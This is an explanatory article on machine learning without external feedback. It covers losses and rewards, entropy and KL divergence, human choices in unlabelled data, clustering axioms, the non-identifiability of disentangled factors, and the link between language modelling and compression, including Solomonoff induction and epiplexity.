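# Learning without external feedback: unsupervised learning, learning to learn, and the objectives that replace human-set goals

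## Labels, rewards, fitness and loss functions

Machine learning programs get better at a task by processing data, instead of following steps that a programmer has written out in full. Most well-known methods depend on feedback from a person or another outside source, which supplies correct answers or scores what the program does. Learning without external feedback covers the methods that use neither during learning. Some look for groups in raw data or predict the next word of a text. Others drive a simulated robot towards whatever it cannot yet predict, or train a language model on its own confidence or on exercises it has written. Researchers often discuss these methods alongside learning to learn, in which a slower optimisation process, the outer loop, changes how a system learns.

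All these systems still optimise some number, so calling one of them free of human guidance is at least partly a claim about where that number comes from. The terms label, reward, fitness and loss are easy to confuse.

### A model, a loss and one gradient step

In machine learning, a model is a formula with adjustable numbers, called parameters. For example, the model fare = w × distance estimates a taxi fare from the length of the ride. Its one parameter, w, starts at 1. For a real ride of 2 kilometres that cost 6 euros, the model outputs 2 euros. The recorded fare of 6 euros is the label, the correct answer that a person or another outside source has attached to a training example.

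The loss is a number computed from the model's output, and training makes it smaller. Barto and Dietterich's *Reinforcement Learning and its Relationship to Supervised Learning* gives squared error as the usual choice for continuous quantities. For the values 6 and 2, the squared error is (6 − 2)² = 16.

The program uses the slope of the loss, called the gradient, to find which way to move w to reduce the loss. The loss on this ride is (6 − 2w)², and calculus gives its gradient as −4 × (6 − 2w), which is −16 at w = 1. The minus sign means that a larger w gives a smaller loss. A gradient step multiplies the gradient by a small number, the learning rate, and subtracts the result from w. With a learning rate of 0.05, w goes from 1 to 1 − 0.05 × (−16) = 1.8. The model's output rises to 3.6 euros and the loss falls to 5.76. A second step takes w to 2.28 and the loss to about 2.07, and further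 steps bring w close to 3, where the loss is zero. With a learning rate of 0.25, the first step would overshoot to w = 5, where the loss is again 16, and the next would return w to 1.

Training a large model repeats this procedure with billions of parameters and an enormous number of examples, and an algorithm called backpropagation computes all the slopes together. A low loss on the training examples does not guarantee good answers on new ones, because a flexible model can fit chance details of its examples in addition to the pattern behind them. Barto and Dietterich describe this failure, which is usually called overfitting.

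In the taxi example, the label came from a taxi meter, and the program's designer chose the rule for turning an output and a label into a loss. Every method that learns by gradient steps has a loss, even methods that use no labels, so having a loss isn't evidence that anybody judged the outputs.

### Answers, scores or only data

In supervised learning, the learner receives the right answer for each training example. A program that reads printed characters, for instance, trains on small images, each labeled with the correct character. The label shows both whether the program's output is wrong and what it should have been.

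Reinforcement learning suits cases where attempts can be scored but nobody can supply the right answer. Barto and Dietterich illustrate it with a person looking for mobile-phone reception in an unfamiliar place. The phone shows only the signal strength at the current spot, not where the best spot is or which way to walk, so the person has to move around and compare. The signal strength corresponds to the reward, a number that measures how good a system's last step or attempt was and that its learning rule uses. The system's policy is the rule it uses to choose its next action. A policy is usually a probability distribution, such as "left with probability 0.7, right with probability 0.3", and learning makes the actions that led to high reward more probable.

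A score carries less information than an answer. If the taxi program received only the score −16 for its guess of 2 euros, it would have to guess again to find out whether the true fare was higher or lower. Barto and Dietterich explain that a learner must search because "better" is relative, so it has to try both of two options to find out which is better. One could define a loss for the phone user as the gap between the best signal in the area and the present one, but computing that gap requires already knowing the best spot, which would make the search unnecessary. Barto and Dietterich also note that a designer can always turn a supervised task into a reinforcement task by giving more reward for less loss, but that there is no general recipe for the reverse.

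Delayed rewards make learning harder still. A chess move may decide a game that ends forty moves later. Many reinforcement learners therefore also learn a value function, an estimate of the total reward to expect from a given situation onwards, and use it to judge moves before the result is known.

Unsupervised learning is learning from unlabelled data without an external reward. A classic case is grouping. Suppose four customers spend 1, 2, 9 and 10 euros a week, and a program has to place two centre points among them. Its loss is the sum of the squared distances from each customer to the nearest centre. The lowest possible loss is 1, with centres at 1.5 and 9.5, compared with a loss of 2 for centres at 2 and 9. The program has separated the light spenders from the heavy ones, although the data contain no such categories. A person still chose the number of groups and the use of squared distance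 to measure the fit.

Learning without correct answers is not necessarily unsupervised. The field's standard textbook, *Reinforcement Learning* (Sutton and Barto, 2018), treats reinforcement learning as a separate kind because it aims to maximise a reward, whereas unsupervised learning typically looks for hidden structure in data.

Self-supervised learning is harder to classify. The model must predict one part of the data from the rest. For example, if the last word of "water boils at a hundred degrees" is hidden, the correct answer is "degrees". With images, a program adds random noise and the model learns to predict the noise. The loss and the gradient step work just as they did for the taxi fare. The philosopher Rothschild (2026), in *The New Associationism*, therefore counts next-word prediction as plain supervised learning whose labels come from the text automatically. But a label, as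 defined above, is one that an outside source attached to the example, and nobody attached "degrees" to the rest of the sentence as a label. By that definition, self-supervised learning is a form of unsupervised learning. The name matters little, since both sides describe the same mechanism, but people did write the sentence, and there is real disagreement about whether that makes the feedback external.

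Today's large language models, the programs behind chatbots, combine these kinds of learning. Developers first train them to predict text. *Extending the Formalism and Theoretical Foundations of Cryptography to AI* (2026) describes the training that follows, which uses labelled examples and rewards derived from human rankings of the models' outputs.

### Reward and fitness

When a hungry fox finds a henhouse and eats, her hunger fades and she becomes more likely to return the next night. Relief from hunger works as a reward because she receives it and it changes what she does. The number of cubs she raises over her life affects which inherited traits are common among later foxes, but her body has no signal for that number, so she cannot learn from it. This reproductive success is her fitness, which is a score of a whole system or lifetime that determines which systems are kept, whether or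 not the system receives it.

*Scalar reward is not enough* (2021), a reply to a well-known paper on reward and intelligence, makes the same separation. It argues that even if reproduction is evolution's single objective, for the organism it is "not a primary reinforcer at all", meaning a reward that an animal responds to without having learned to. Hunger, thirst and sexual satisfaction are primary reinforcers. Singh, Lewis and colleagues go a little further in *Intrinsically Motivated Reinforcement Learning*. Sex is more closely tied to reproductive success than childhood play is, but in their account both only predict it. The same would be true of whatever the fox feels when her cubs cry.

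Rewards also differ from fitness in that they arrive at each step of a life, while a fitness function takes the whole history of a life and returns one score. *Where Do Rewards Come From?* (Singh, Lewis and Barto, 2009) uses a simulation to show how much the two can differ. A simulated animal lives on a small grid with food in one corner and water in another. Its fitness rises by one for each time step on which it is not hungry. Drinking adds nothing directly, but the animal cannot eat while it is thirsty. The researchers tried 3,240 reward functions, let the animal learn under each for 75,000 steps, and compared the resulting fitness.

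The best reward function gave the animal a reason to drink, although drinking did not count towards fitness. It gave −0.05 for being hungry and thirsty and only −0.01 for being hungry but not thirsty. Every reward function that beat the best copy of the fitness rule penalised thirst in this way. Some others made drinking so attractive that the animal did not eat often enough, which reduced its fitness. *Mimicking Evolution with Reinforcement Learning* (2020) describes a reward function as aligned with evolution when maximising the reward also maximises fitness, which was not true of these.

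The simulation is limited as a model of nature because the researchers wrote the fitness rule and ran the selection themselves. But it shows that a learner can improve on a score that its learning rule never uses, if something else uses that score to choose the learner's rewards.

### Surprise, entropy and Kullback-Leibler divergence

Most objectives that need neither labels nor outside rewards use three quantities from information theory, the mathematics of messages and uncertainty. A coin that lands heads three times in four is enough to work them out.

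Surprise belongs to a single event. It is minus the logarithm of the probability that a model gave to what actually happened:

surprise = −log₂ q(outcome)

With base-2 logarithms, surprise is measured in bits. A model that has the correct probabilities for the coin gives heads 0.75 and tails 0.25, so heads carries a surprise of 0.415 bits and tails carries 2 bits. An event the model considers certain carries none. Because of the logarithm, surprises add up. Two heads in a row have a probability of 0.5625 and a surprise of 0.83 bits, twice the surprise of one. The surprise of a text is therefore the sum of the surprises of its words, each given the words before it. This sum, or its average per word, is the usual loss for a model that predicts text. If the model gives "degrees" a probability of 0.25, its loss on that word is 2 bits. Changing the parameters to raise the probability to 0.5 cuts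 the loss to 1 bit.

Entropy is the average surprise of a source for a model that has its probabilities exactly right:

H(p) = −Σ p(x) log₂ p(x)

For the biased coin this is 0.75 × 0.415 + 0.25 × 2 = 0.811 bits. A fair coin has an entropy of 1 bit, the maximum for two outcomes, and a coin that always lands heads has an entropy of zero. Entropy is the lowest long-run average surprise that any model can achieve, so no model of the biased coin can average below 0.811 bits per toss. The remaining uncertainty comes from the coin itself.

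Kullback-Leibler divergence measures the extra surprise that a wrong model pays on top of that floor. For true probabilities p and model probabilities q,

D(p‖q) = Σ p(x) log₂ [p(x) / q(x)]

If the model assigns equal probabilities to heads and tails for the biased coin, each toss carries 1 bit of surprise, whichever way it lands. The lowest possible average is 0.811 bits, so the divergence is the difference, 0.189 bits. The divergence is zero only when the two distributions agree. It also depends on their order. If the coin were fair and the model gave heads a probability of three in four, the divergence would be 0.208 bits. It is infinite if the model gives zero probability to something that can happen. The same formula can compare two policies, and developers use it to keep further training from moving a language model too far from its starting point.

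These quantities differ in what a program needs in order to compute them. To compute surprise, it needs an outcome, such as the result of a coin toss or the next word in a text. It can compute the entropy of a model's predictions from the predictions alone, and low entropy is one common measure of a model's confidence. A confident model can still be very inaccurate. A model that gives tails a probability of 0.99 has an entropy of only 0.08 bits in its predictions, but on this coin, which favours heads, its average surprise is about 4.99 bits per toss, roughly five times what it would be if the model treated the coin as fair.

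## What it means to learn without external feedback

Barto, Singh and Lewis argue in *Intrinsically Motivated Machines* that all reward signals arise inside the learner, so learning without external feedback can't be defined as learning from a signal that arises inside the system. That definition is meant to include a robot that rewards itself for finding something new and exclude a dog that gets a biscuit for sitting. But the signal that changes what the dog does next comes from circuits in its brain and depends on how hungry the dog is. The robot's reward also depends partly on its surroundings, since novelty depends on what is in the room as well as on what the robot can already predict.

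Computer programs raise the same problem. The taxi program computes its loss on the same machine as its estimates, but the fares come from a taxi meter. A programmer could copy every fare into the program's memory before training starts. The whole learning signal would then come from inside the program, but the program would learn exactly the same thing.

Barto and colleagues also reject a related definition, that intrinsic rewards are those an animal has learned to value because they predict food or safety. Children explore very soon after birth, before they have had much chance to learn this link. Barto and colleagues think intrinsic and extrinsic rewards differ only in how closely they are tied to reproductive success. Childhood play, for example, is less closely tied to it than sex is.

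Their objection rules out defining external feedback by where its source is located, but a definition based on what the source depends on can still work. Under this definition, external feedback is a judgement of a system's outputs or behaviour from a source that does not depend on the system's own state. The test is whether the judgement stays the same when the system's parameters or memory change but its output does not. The fare for the 2-kilometre ride passes, because it stays at 6 euros whatever the value of w. A reward for novelty fails, because a robot that has already explored the room finds less in it that is new, which changes the reward.

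The test is less helpful for text. The word "degrees" at the end of a sentence doesn't depend on the model's state either. The person who wrote it was not judging a model's output, but neither was the taxi meter. A single yes-or-no definition hides too many differences of this kind, so it is more useful to ask four questions about a system:

- Who chose the data?
- Who wrote the objective?
- What scores the outputs during learning?
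- Who picks among the trained versions?

Five systems show how much the answers vary. The simplest, k-means, separated light spenders from heavy ones by placing centre points among them. A next-word predictor learns from text that developers collect from the web. A self-play Go program plays both sides of the board game and learns from who wins. A maths model trained on its own majority vote answers each question many times and is rewarded for each answer that matches the most common one. In pretraining on self-generated programs, the system produces small programs, a computer runs them, and a model learns to predict the results before it trains on any human text.

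| System | Who chose the data? | Who wrote the objective? | What scores the outputs? | Who picks among trained versions? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| k-means clustering | An analyst | The method's inventors; the analyst sets the number of groups | Distances between the data and the centres | The program keeps the run with the lowest loss; the analyst compares different numbers of groups |
| Next-word predictor | People wrote the text; developers collected and filtered it | Developers | The word that actually comes next | Developers, usually with test questions that have known answers |
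| Go program with self-play | The program, by playing | Developers, who turned wins into rewards | The rules of Go | Developers, often through matches between versions |
| Maths model with majority vote | People, who wrote the questions | Developers | The model's own other answers | Developers, usually with an answer key |
| Pretraining on self-generated programs | The system, in a programming language that people designed | Developers | The results of running the programs | Developers, usually with tests on human data |

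People wrote the objective in every case, but the scoring differs. The Go program uses no human games or human judge, but it still receives external feedback, because the rules of Go determine who has won, and the result on a given board would be the same whatever the program's parameters were. Although people wrote the maths model's questions, its reward depends entirely on its own answers. If its parameters changed, the majority answer could change too, and an answer that had earned a reward could stop earning one.

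### Human choices in unlabelled data

It is tempting to infer that a system trained without labels has had no human guidance. The argument against that inference goes as follows:

1. What a system learns without labels depends on its data and its objective.
2. People choose the data, and their choices reflect what they find worth recording.
3. People choose the objective, and different objectives give different results on the same data.
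4. The data alone do not determine which of those results is right.
5. People also choose which trained version to keep, usually with the help of labels.
6. Therefore, what a system learns without labels still depends on human guidance.

Someone has to specify an objective for a learning system whether or not the data has labels. Lakshmanan (2026), in *Learning in Function Spaces*, describes both supervised and unsupervised learning as a search for the function that minimises some quantity J. J measures prediction error when there are labels and something about the structure of the data when there are none. In k-means, for example, J is the sum of squared distances from each data point to its nearest centre.

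The fullest case about the choice of data comes from computer vision. Lao (2026), in *Position*, argues that unlabelled pictures contain human decisions. A person who photographs a cup usually puts it in the middle of the frame. When Lao searched the web for pictures of cups, many of the top results had the handle on the right, and a search for tigers returned mostly standard poses and viewpoints. A model can learn from these photographers' habits without any labels.

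Lao also tracked the word "unsupervised" in paper titles at CVPR, a leading vision conference. The share of titles containing it peaked at nearly 4% in 2021 and fell to about 1% by 2025. A change in how researchers title papers could explain that, so Lao had a language model scan the full text of all 17,435 CVPR papers from 2015 to 2025. The share it classified as unsupervised or self-supervised rose from 10.13% in 2015 to 22.17% in 2021, then fell to 12.85% in 2025.

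Lao and his assistants then checked by hand all 287 CVPR papers from 2020 to 2025 with "unsupervised" in the title. A growing share relied on a model already trained elsewhere. Much of this reliance was on a few models, including CLIP, which learned from images paired with text that people wrote. A method that builds on CLIP may use no labels of its own, but it still benefits from millions of human descriptions.

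These counts describe how researchers build and name their systems, but they don't measure how much human choices affect what a system learns. Lao's comparison of models from the DINO family is better evidence for that. These models train without labels, by learning to give similar outputs for different views of the same picture. Researchers test them by using labelled data to train a simple classifier on those outputs, then measuring how well it recognises objects. Accuracy rose as the training set grew, as long as the pictures centred on objects, but fell when the larger training set contained more general scenes.

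Lao's explanation is that the objective suits only some pictures. Two crops of a centred cup both show the cup, but two crops of a busy street might show a bus and a tree, and the objective still trains the model to treat them as the same thing. Similarly, mirroring a picture to create an extra view does no harm with a cat but can reverse the meaning of a road sign. This explanation is plausible, but the accuracy test used ImageNet, a collection that people organised around objects, so part of the drop could come from a poorer match between the training and test pictures.

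Lao concedes that some useful assumptions come from geometry and motion, not from human habits, even though people decided to use them. A system can learn to estimate depth because geometry limits how a scene can look from different positions. It can separate an object from its background because the two move independently.

A system can have a great deal of human guidance and still receive no external feedback. A photographer who centres a cup influences what a model will learn, but never judges anything the model does. The distinction between supervised and unsupervised learning is therefore more than a matter of words, even though people design every sensor and every objective. Lao accepts that learning without assumptions is impossible and concludes that researchers should state theirs. That is sensible advice, but it doesn't address the difference between guidance and feedback.

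### Why the distances alone do not settle the groups

Clustering shows how much depends on the objective. In 2002 Jon Kleinberg proposed three requirements, or axioms, for any method that divides points into groups using only the distances between them. He proved that no method can meet all three. Ackerman and Ben-David, in *Measures of Clustering Quality*, restate the axioms, which are easy to picture with towns along a road:

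- **Scale invariance:** multiplying all distances by the same number, as in a change from kilometres to metres, must not change the groups.
- **Richness:** every possible grouping must be the result for some set of distances.
- **Consistency:** if towns in the same group move closer together and towns in different groups move further apart, the groups must not change.

Three towns are enough to show the conflict. By richness, the method must keep all three apart for some set of distances. Suppose it does so when they lie at kilometres 0, 4 and 8. For some other set of distances, it must group the first two and leave out the third. Suppose it does so when they lie at kilometres 0, 1 and 10.

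Multiplying the positions 0, 1 and 10 by four gives 0, 4 and 40. By scale invariance, the first two towns must still form a group. But no distance is shorter than it was at 0, 4 and 8, where every town was on its own, so by consistency every town must stay on its own. The method would have to both group the first two towns and keep them apart. Other distances, including ones that towns along a road could not have, lead to the same contradiction, because a large enough multiplier always exists.

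Giving up one axiom removes the conflict. Consider a method that keeps joining the nearest neighbours and needs a rule for when to stop:

- If it stops at two groups, it can never produce three, which violates richness.
- If it stops when the next gap is longer than 2 kilometres, the groups change when all the distances double, which violates scale invariance.
- If it stops when the next gap is longer than a quarter of the longest distance, it violates consistency. Towns at 0, 3 and 6 stay separate, but when the last one moves to 20, the first two become a group.

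The distances contain nothing that would favour one stopping rule over another, so whoever designs the method has to choose.

Ackerman and Ben-David reply that the impossibility comes from how Kleinberg set up the problem. With the last of these stopping rules, for example, grouping the first two towns seems reasonable once the third is far away, although it violates consistency. In their own example, six tight groups form three even better ones after permitted changes. Such changes should not make the old grouping worse, but they can improve another grouping more.

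They therefore apply the axioms to a measure of how good a grouping is, and show that a measure can meet all three. One such measure takes each point that isn't a centre, divides its distance from the nearest centre by its distance from the second nearest, and averages the results. Suppose four customers spend 1, 2, 9 and 10 euros, and the customers at 2 and 9 are the centres. The other two are each 1 euro from the nearest centre and 8 euros from the next, so the measure is 1/8, whether spending is counted in euros or cents.

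This is a good answer to anyone who takes Kleinberg's theorem to mean that clustering has no coherent definition. A person still has to choose a measure, because Ackerman and Ben-David offer several that meet the axioms. One suits compact groups around a centre and another suits long chains of neighbouring points. They also point out that the k-means loss is not a fair way to compare results with different numbers of groups. On the four customers, it falls to zero if each customer gets a separate group, even if four is the wrong number.

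### Hidden factors that the data cannot identify

The same problem arises even in tasks that have a definite right answer, unlike clustering, which has no agreed definition of a good group. Suppose a computer draws pictures of a disc at random horizontal and vertical positions, and a learning system sees only the pictures, so the two positions are hidden factors. The system has to describe each picture with two numbers, one tracking the disc's horizontal position and the other its vertical position. Researchers call such a description disentangled.

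Locatello, Bauer and colleagues (2018), in *Challenging Common Assumptions in the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations*, proved that no method can do this for arbitrary data without further assumptions, even with unlimited pictures. The simplest case uses Gaussian distributions, which have the shape of a bell curve. Let the horizontal position x and the vertical position y be independent, each with a Gaussian distribution centred on zero and with the same spread. Plotted together, many such pairs form a round cloud. Turning the axes by 45 degrees gives two new numbers:

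u = (x + y)/√2, v = (x − y)/√2

The probability of a point in the cloud depends only on its distance from the centre, which is the same in both descriptions because x² + y² = u² + v². So u and v are also independent, with the same bell curves as x and y. But u and v each combine the two positions. A disc at x = 1 and y = 1 has u = 1.41 and v = 0. Moving it sideways to x = 2 changes both, to u = 2.12 and v = 0.71.

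A model that samples u and v and converts them into pictures produces exactly the same pictures, equally often, as one that samples x and y. The pictures therefore cannot show which pair is the true one, which in statistical terms means that the factors are not identifiable.

Hyvärinen, Khemakhem and Monti (2023) explain in *Identifiability of latent-variable and structural-equation models* that statisticians have long known about this problem and can solve it in some cases. If each measurement is a weighted sum of independent hidden factors that don't follow a bell curve (a Gaussian distribution), a program can recover the factors by looking for the combinations of measurements that are least like a bell curve. This works because a sum of independent quantities is generally closer to a bell curve than the quantities themselves. The method, called independent component analysis, can separate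 signals that are mixed together in a set of recordings.

The solution fails when there are no limits on how the factors can combine. *On the Identifiability of Nonlinear ICA* (2022) explains why. One can stretch each factor until it follows a bell curve, rotate the axes as above, and then undo the stretching. The new numbers have the same distribution as the original factors but mix them together. Locatello and colleagues use this construction to show that any set of two or more independent, continuous factors has infinitely many such alternatives.

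Real pictures are far from arbitrary, so a method might still succeed in practice. To test this, Locatello and colleagues trained more than 12,000 models on seven sets of images, such as simple shapes and cars. They used six methods, each with its own objective for encouraging separate factors, and ran each objective at six strengths and from 50 random starting points. They then scored the models with six measures of disentanglement. On average, the choice of objective explained only 37% of the variation in the scores. The objective and its strength together explained 59%, and the rest came from the random starting point.

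Because so much depends on chance, someone has to pick out the good runs, but all six measures of disentanglement need a substantial number of labels or full knowledge of how the images were made. Locatello, Bauer and colleagues (2020), in *A Commentary on the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations*, found no way to tell good runs from bad ones without supervision. Scores that need no labels, such as how accurately a model reconstructs its input, had no clear relation to disentanglement. They also tried choosing settings on one labelled set of images and using them on another, but this did at least as well as a random choice in only 59.3% of trials.

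This experiment is the clearest evidence here for the premise about choosing among trained versions, but it covers only one family of methods on fairly artificial pictures. The researchers also found no reliable sign that disentangled descriptions let a system learn later tasks from fewer examples, so a system that fails to separate the factors may still be useful.

Later work recovers the factors by using more than separate pictures. In *Towards Nonlinear Disentanglement in Natural Data with Temporal Sparse Coding*, Klindt, Schott and colleagues (2020) use the order of frames in a video. They measured more than 300,000 changes in the position and size of objects in real videos, and found that most were small, with occasional large jumps. Suppose the disc moves like this, often making a large move in one direction while barely moving in the other. Such a move changes only one of x and y by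 much, but it changes both u and v. A model that expects large changes in one number at a time can therefore rule out u and v.

Klindt and colleagues proved that a model with this expectation recovers the true factors, apart from their order and signs, if it matches the distribution of successive pairs of frames. The proof requires the changes to be sparser than a Gaussian distribution would make them, because Gaussian changes would form a round cloud and the axes could rotate freely again. The model must also have the correct distribution of changes, and the researchers acknowledge that real data will often depart from their assumptions. Even so, their method often beat earlier ones on standard tests.

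Time order is one of several kinds of side information. *Nonlinear ICA Using Auxiliary Variables and Generalized Contrastive Learning* (2018) shows that, under certain conditions, any observed variable that influences the hidden factors can be used to recover them. *Finite-Sample Analysis of Nonlinear Independent Component Analysis* (2026) lists time segments, experimental conditions and class labels as examples. These require very different amounts of human input. A camera records the order of its frames automatically, while a class label is ordinary supervision. Some methods need no side information. *Towards Interpretable Deep Generative Models via Causal Representation Learning* (2025) reviews results in which it is enough to assume that the factors fall into distinct clusters.

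Each of these remedies adds an assumption or information that the separate pictures did not contain. Locatello's theorem therefore supports the claim that learning needs assumptions, which is weaker than the claim that it needs human judges. For example, researchers chose to use the order of video frames, but the way objects move comes from the world.

### A weak and a strict sense

In a weak sense, a system learns without external feedback if nothing outside it judges its outputs while it learns. Two of the five systems clearly meet this condition. The k-means program computes its loss from unlabelled data, and the maths model gets its reward from its own answers. The next-word predictor meets it if the text counts as data and not as a set of correct answers. The same applies to pretraining on self-generated programs, where the results of running the programs replace the text. The Go program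 does not meet it, because the rules of Go determine whether it has won.

In the strict sense, learning without external feedback means that no person or other outside source supplies the data, writes the objective, scores the outputs or picks among the trained versions. None of the five systems meets this condition, because people wrote all of their objectives. Animals would not meet it either, since evolution selected the rewards they learn from. Pretraining on self-generated programs comes closest because it uses no human text or questions, but people still design the programming language and compare the trained models.

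The same systems can rank differently under the two senses. The Go program learns without any human games, yet it fails even the weak condition. The next-word predictor can meet that condition even though it learns only from text that people wrote.

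## Objectives computed from data: prediction, compression and agreement

A next-word predictor has only text to learn from, and its usual loss is the total surprise of that text. Most language models work with symbols called tokens, which are words or pieces of words. For a sequence of symbols, the loss is

L = −Σ log₂ q(xᵢ | x₁, …, xᵢ₋₁)

Here xᵢ is the symbol at position i, and q is the probability the model assigned to it, given the earlier symbols. This sum is the cross-entropy loss. Suppose the alphabet has 16 symbols and the model gives the next four true symbols the probabilities 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and 1/2. Their surprises are 1, 2, 3 and 1 bits, so the loss is 7 bits. A model that gave all 16 symbols equal probability would have a loss of 4 bits on each, or 16 bits in total.

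### The loss as the length of a file

Arithmetic coding can use the model's probabilities to compress the text into a file of about the same 7 bits. The coder starts with the interval from 0 to 1 and divides it among the 16 symbols in proportion to their probabilities. It keeps the part that belongs to the true first symbol, which is half the interval, and divides that part in the same way for the second symbol. After four symbols, the remaining interval has a width of 1/2 × 1/4 × 1/8 × 1/2 = 1/128, and a binary number of about seven digits can identify it. A decoder with the same model can repeat the divisions, check which part contains the number, and recover the text one symbol at a time.

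Rounding adds at most a bit or two to the whole compressed file, so a training step that lowers the loss on a text also shortens its file. Delétang, Ruoss and colleagues conclude in *Language Modeling Is Compression* (2023) that training a language model already trains it to compress as much as possible.

Compressed lengths can also be converted into probabilities. If adding "degrees" to a sentence makes its compressed file 3 bits longer, the word can be treated as having a probability of 2⁻³, or 1/8. Delétang and colleagues used ordinary compression programs such as gzip to generate new data in this way. The method is only approximate, because the values for all the possible next symbols may not add up to one. *Language Modeling is Monotone Compression* (2026) proves that good next-token models are equivalent to good compressors of a restricted kind, called monotone.

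Delétang and colleagues also tested compression on data other than text. Chinchilla, a 70-billion-parameter language model trained mainly on text, compressed pieces of photographs to 43.4% of their original size and recorded speech to 16.4%. The image format PNG compressed the photographs to 58.5%, and the audio format FLAC compressed the speech to 30.3%.

These figures leave out the size of the model, although the decoder needs the model too. Llama 2, with 7 billion parameters, compressed a gigabyte of Wikipedia to 8.9% of its size. The model takes up about 14 gigabytes, so the total including the model was 1,409% of the original. *Compression Represents Intelligence Linearly* (2024) also notes that, strictly speaking, the parameters should be counted. Instead of the parameters, a sender can transmit the training program, which the receiver uses to train an identical model while decoding.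 This is slow, but it gives a fairer measure of how much a model has learned from the data.

### Solomonoff's weighting of short programs

Compressing old data helps with new data only if the same patterns continue, and the old data cannot guarantee that. *Understanding Generalization Requires Universal Induction* (Ebtekar, Hutter and Sutherland, 2026) illustrates this with functions that map each whole number from 0 to 18 to a whole number in the same range. Suppose an unknown function gives 4 for 4, 8 for 8 and 11 for 11. About 288 quintillion functions fit these observations, and as many of them give 9 for 0 as give the natural guess, 0. A learner that considered them all equally likely would have learned nothing about the value at 0. Any learner that does better than chance must therefore favour some functions from the start.

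In 1964 Ray Solomonoff proposed favouring short programs. His predictor combines every possible prediction program and gives a program of ℓ bits a starting weight of 2^(−ℓ), so each extra bit halves the weight. The probability it assigns to a sequence x is

S(x) = Σ 2^(−ℓ(p)) p(x)

where p(x) is the probability that program p assigns to x. Suppose there were only two programs. One is 2 bits long and treats every binary digit as a fair coin toss, and the other is 5 bits long and predicts 0 and 1 in strict alternation. Their starting weights are 1/4 and 1/32. If the data begin 010, the coin program has given them a probability of 1/8 and the alternating program a probability of 1, so each now contributes 1/32 to the sum. After 0101010101, the coin program contributes only 1/4,096, and the alternating program accounts for more than 99% of the total.

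Since S(x) includes every program's contribution, it is at least as large as any one of them. In terms of surprise, this means that

−log₂ S(x) ≤ −log₂ p(x) + ℓ(p)

The total prediction loss of Solomonoff's predictor is therefore at most 1,000 bits higher than that of a 1,000-bit program, however long the data are. Over a billion symbols, this difference is negligible. The guarantee covers every program at once, so nobody has to know in advance which one suits the data.

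Nobody can run this predictor, because some programs never finish and no general method can identify them all. The length of a program also depends on the programming language. The choice of language matters less as the data grow, because a translator between two languages has a fixed length. But real data are finite, and Ebtekar and colleagues point out that a suitable language can make any preference look like a preference for simplicity.

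Ebtekar and colleagues measure program length relative to all the information a learner already has access to. A rival can then outpredict Solomonoff's method only to the extent that its code already contains information about the data. This explains why the choice of programming language need not be arbitrary. The resulting predictor is still impossible to run, but Ebtekar and colleagues see preliminary evidence that leading AI systems roughly approximate it.

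### Sutskever's argument from joint compression

Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI, used related ideas to explain why training on unlabelled data should help with a task. He spoke on 14 August 2023 at the Simons Institute, a centre for computing theory in Berkeley, and the programme reproduced by the blog Nuit Blanche (2023) lists his talk as "An observation on Generalization". According to the transcript in *On Ilya Sutskever's A Theory of Unsupervised Learning*, he began by saying that supervised learning has a mathematical guarantee. A model that makes few errors on its training examples will also make few on new examples from the same source, provided it has fewer adjustable degrees of freedom than training examples. He said unsupervised learning has no such guarantee, because people train the model on one objective and care about another.

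Sutskever's answer starts with a file X of unlabelled data, such as a large collection of speech recordings, and a file Y of data for a task, such as recordings with transcripts. Suppose a compressor reduces X to 800 megabytes and Y to 100 megabytes separately, but reduces the two together to 860 megabytes. The 40 megabytes saved come from patterns that the files share, and a better compressor would save more. Sutskever says a method has low regret if no other method could have used X to help much more with Y.

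The ideal compressor would find the shortest program that outputs the data, whose length is called the data's Kolmogorov complexity. This compressor has low regret because its program is at most slightly longer than any rival's compressed file plus the code needed to unpack it. Like Solomonoff's predictor, it cannot be computed. Sutskever connects it to practice by arguing that a neural network works like a small computer, so training it by gradient steps amounts to searching through the programs it can run. Training on X and Y together then approximates joint compression, as long as the model does not overfit, and larger networks should approximate it better.

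Sutskever drew his evidence from images, because the behaviour of language models has a simpler explanation, namely that they learn which words tend to follow which on the internet. In 2020 OpenAI trained iGPT to predict the next pixel of an image, then tested it with a simple classifier, much as others test the DINO models. Models that predicted pixels better also classified images better. On ImageNet, iGPT came close to the best unsupervised methods of the time but did not match them.

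This result fits the argument, but it shows only that the two kinds of accuracy improved together on these pictures. The argument depends on X and Y sharing patterns, which nothing guarantees. Sutskever acknowledges that unlabelled data may be useless for a task. Low regret means only that nobody else could have got much more out of the data.

File length also counts every bit equally. In a photograph of a cup, a few bits are enough to record that the object is a cup, while the exact brightness of every pixel takes up most of the file. Some of that detail is random, so no model can compress it, but some is partly predictable, such as the weave of a tablecloth. A model can lower its loss by using parameters to predict the threads, even though few tasks require them. *Why We Care About Understanding* (2026) raises a related problem by comparing the astronomer Kepler with a stenographer. Shorthand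 would have compressed the record of the planets' positions, as Kepler's laws did, but only the laws explained the planets' motion.

The comparison between neural networks and the ideal compressor is also weak because real models have limited computing power. A well-encrypted file may have low Kolmogorov complexity, because a short program containing a simple message, the key and the encryption algorithm can produce it, but a model without the key can't distinguish the file from noise. *Does compression research have any analogue of training behavior in ML research?*, a forum post about the talk, recounts another objection, from the audience, that the order of the data affects what a neural network learns but not Kolmogorov complexity.

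### Structure that a limited learner can extract

Finzi, Qiu and colleagues (2026), in *From Entropy to Epiplexity*, respond by including the limit on computing power in the definition. They consider every program P that can assign probabilities to the data X, and generate samples like them, within a time limit T. From these they choose the one that minimises

|P| + E[log₂ 1/P(X)]

The first term is the length of the program in bits, and the second is the expected surprise of the data under that program. For the program with the lowest total, Finzi and colleagues call the first term the epiplexity of the data and the second the time-bounded entropy. Epiplexity measures the structure that a learner with limited computing power can extract, and the time-bounded entropy measures what still looks random to that learner.

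A program of perhaps 100 bits can give each of a million fair coin tosses a probability of one half, which leaves a million bits of surprise. A longer program would not reduce the surprise, because the tosses contain no pattern. Random noise therefore has very high entropy and almost no epiplexity. A string that alternates between 0 and 1 has little of either. Epiplexity is high only when the data have enough structure to justify a long program, in which each added rule removes more bits of surprise than it adds to the program's length.

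Finzi and colleagues prove a similar result for pseudorandom generators, programs that stretch a short random seed into a long string that no fast program can distinguish from coin tosses. With unlimited time, an observer could try every seed, so the ordinary entropy is only the length of the seed. For an observer with limited computing time, the entropy is almost the full length of the string and the epiplexity stays close to constant. Data can therefore be hard to predict without being instructive. For this reason, Cowsik, Dolev and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Play Pretraining with Zero Data*, chose not to reward a program-writing model merely for producing hard-to-predict sequences.

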